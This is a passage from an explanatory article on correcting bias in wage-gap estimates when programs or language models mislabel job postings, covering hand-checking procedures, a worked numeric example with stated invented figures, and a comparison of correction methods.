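The pay difference also varied between groups of jobs. After correction, Farahat estimates it at 0.12 to 0.13 for remote jobs and 0.20 to 0.21 for on-site jobs if they became remote. An ordinary regression reports one average of the two and gives more weight to the smaller group, as Słoczyński has shown. In these data, the figure for remote jobs had 81 percent of the weight. A program that missed half of the remote jobs made that group look even smaller, which raised its weight to 92 percent. This shift accounts for about a fifth of the total bias.

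Even with correct labels, neither figure would measure the effect of remote work on pay. Li, Sauvagnat and Schmitz (2026), in *The Work-from-home Wage Premium*, found in French administrative data that people who worked from home earned 12 percent more per hour than on-site workers in the same detailed occupation, industry and area. Characteristics of the workers and firms explained about half of this gap, and the rest largely reflected these workers' higher pay before the pandemic.

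### Checking labels by hand

The remedy is to have people read a random sample of postings, both labelled and unlabelled, and use their answers to correct the estimate. Farahat sets out a procedure for this, which works for a skill as well as for remote work:

1. Write down what counts as asking for the skill, including doubtful cases such as "Excel a plus".
2. Sort the postings into groups by how likely the program is to label them, given their industry, occupation and other controls. Draw postings at random from the labelled and the unlabelled part of every group, and record the chance of selection for each.
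3. Hide pay, or whatever outcome the regression uses, along with the program's label, and shuffle the postings.
4. Have two readers code each posting independently and quote the words that decided it. Settle disagreements with the written rule, and mark postings that do not say as undetermined.
5. Start with 150 to 300 postings to see which kind of error matters most, and spend the rest of the reading there.
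6. Correct the group averages with the readers' answers, and calculate the estimate from the corrected averages.

This example uses invented numbers to show the last step for a single group. A program labels 300 of 10,000 postings. The average pay is $50,500 across all postings, $60,000 for the labelled ones and about $50,200 for the unlabelled ones, so the uncorrected difference is about $9,800.

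Readers check 100 of the 300 labelled postings and find 20 false positives, which pay $50,000 on average. Each stands for three postings, so about 60 labels are wrong. They also check 485 of the 9,700 unlabelled postings and find five misses, which pay $70,000 on average. Each of these stands for 20, so the program missed about 100 postings. The corrected number that ask for the skill is 300 − 60 + 100 = 340, and their total pay is

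300 × $60,000 − 60 × $50,000 + 100 × $70,000 = $22 million

That is about $64,700 each, compared with an average of $50,000 for the other 9,660 postings, so the corrected difference is $14,700. The correction doesn't assume that errors are unrelated to pay, because the readers' sample shows what the missed postings pay. But the result depends heavily on five postings. If they had paid $60,000 on average, the corrected difference would have been about $11,700.

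Hiding pay from coders matters because seeing it can influence how they decide doubtful cases. Farahat first coded 200 postings with the salary visible and later recoded them without it. The judgments made with the salary visible varied with pay about three times as steeply as the later ones, although the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. When Farahat deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, 6 to 12 percent of postings lost their wording about remote work, so it is better to mask only the amounts.

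A language model can be one of the two readers, as Claude was in Farahat's study. The two readers agreed on only 67 to 73 percent of postings before they settled their differences, and they disagreed mostly about hybrid and similar jobs. The corrected estimate therefore depends on the rule the researcher chooses.

### What the corrections assume and cost

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, also argue that estimates based on a language model's labels are valid only when combined with a hand-checked sample. According to Farahat, their correction works whether the label explains the outcome or is the outcome. When the skill is the outcome, the researcher measures the average labeling error separately for, say, software buyers and other firms, then subtracts the difference between the two errors from the measured effect.

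The main methods differ in what people have to read and what the researcher has to assume.

| Method | What people read | Main assumption | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on hand-read postings only | A random sample, linked to pay | The readers are right | Wide intervals |
| Correction from error rates (Battaglia and colleagues; Christensen and colleagues) | A small sample, with no need for pay data | Errors are unrelated to pay, and the miss rate is known or equals the false-positive rate | Wrong if the program misses better-paid jobs |
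| Correction from a sample linked to pay (Ludwig and colleagues; Farahat) | Labelled and unlabelled postings | The readers are right | Many unlabelled postings to read |

When the true answer and the outcome never appear in the same data, the only option is to correct the estimates using error rates. For instance, a survey might record whether people use a skill at work but not which posting they answered. *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates* (Christensen and Hansen, 2026) provides a guide and free software for such cases.

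Christensen and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many artificial samples. Resampling the postings with their existing labels repeats the bias. In a simulation with 8,000 observations and about 1.1 percent of labels wrong, intervals from that method contained the true value 15.5 percent of the time. Christensen and colleagues' method instead generates a true label and a possibly mistaken one for each observation at the measured error rates, and its intervals contained the true value 94.5 percent of the time. That share fell to 79 percent when only 5 percent of observations really had the label and the program missed a third of them, so the correction is least reliable for rare skills that a program codes badly.

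Another approach uses the hand-read sample to predict the true label from the program's label, then puts the predictions into the regression. Battaglia and colleagues found that this gave intervals that were too narrow in a simulation where people had labelled 1,000 of 25,000 observations. The method understates the uncertainty in the relationship between the two labels, which is estimated from only those 1,000 observations.

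Topic models need a different remedy because they give each posting a share of every topic, so there are no wrong labels to count. Their error comes from short texts. In another of Battaglia and colleagues' simulations, with 10,000 documents, intervals contained the true effect of a topic 91 percent of the time when each document had 200 words, but only 58 percent when it had 10. Estimating the topics and the regression in a single model raised both figures to about 95 percent. This takes much more computing, and the researcher has to specify how the regression errors and topic shares are distributed.

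Most of the work in building a sample linked to pay is reading the postings. Farahat calculates that a standard error of 0.03 on the pay difference for remote jobs would take about 1,500 postings with the location rule, and 2,100 to 3,000 with the language model alone. At two minutes a posting, two people reading 1,500 postings would each need 50 hours. Farahat's first 350 postings were enough to show that missed postings caused about 91 percent of the bias, with a 90 percent interval from 58 to 99 percent. If a pilot like this finds few missed postings, and they pay about the same as those the program caught, the correction from error rates may be sufficient and would take less work.

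The amount of hand reading a study needs does not depend on how many postings the program codes, so a study of a hundred million postings needs no more than a study of fifty thousand. But a study that covers ten years needs a hand-read sample from each year.
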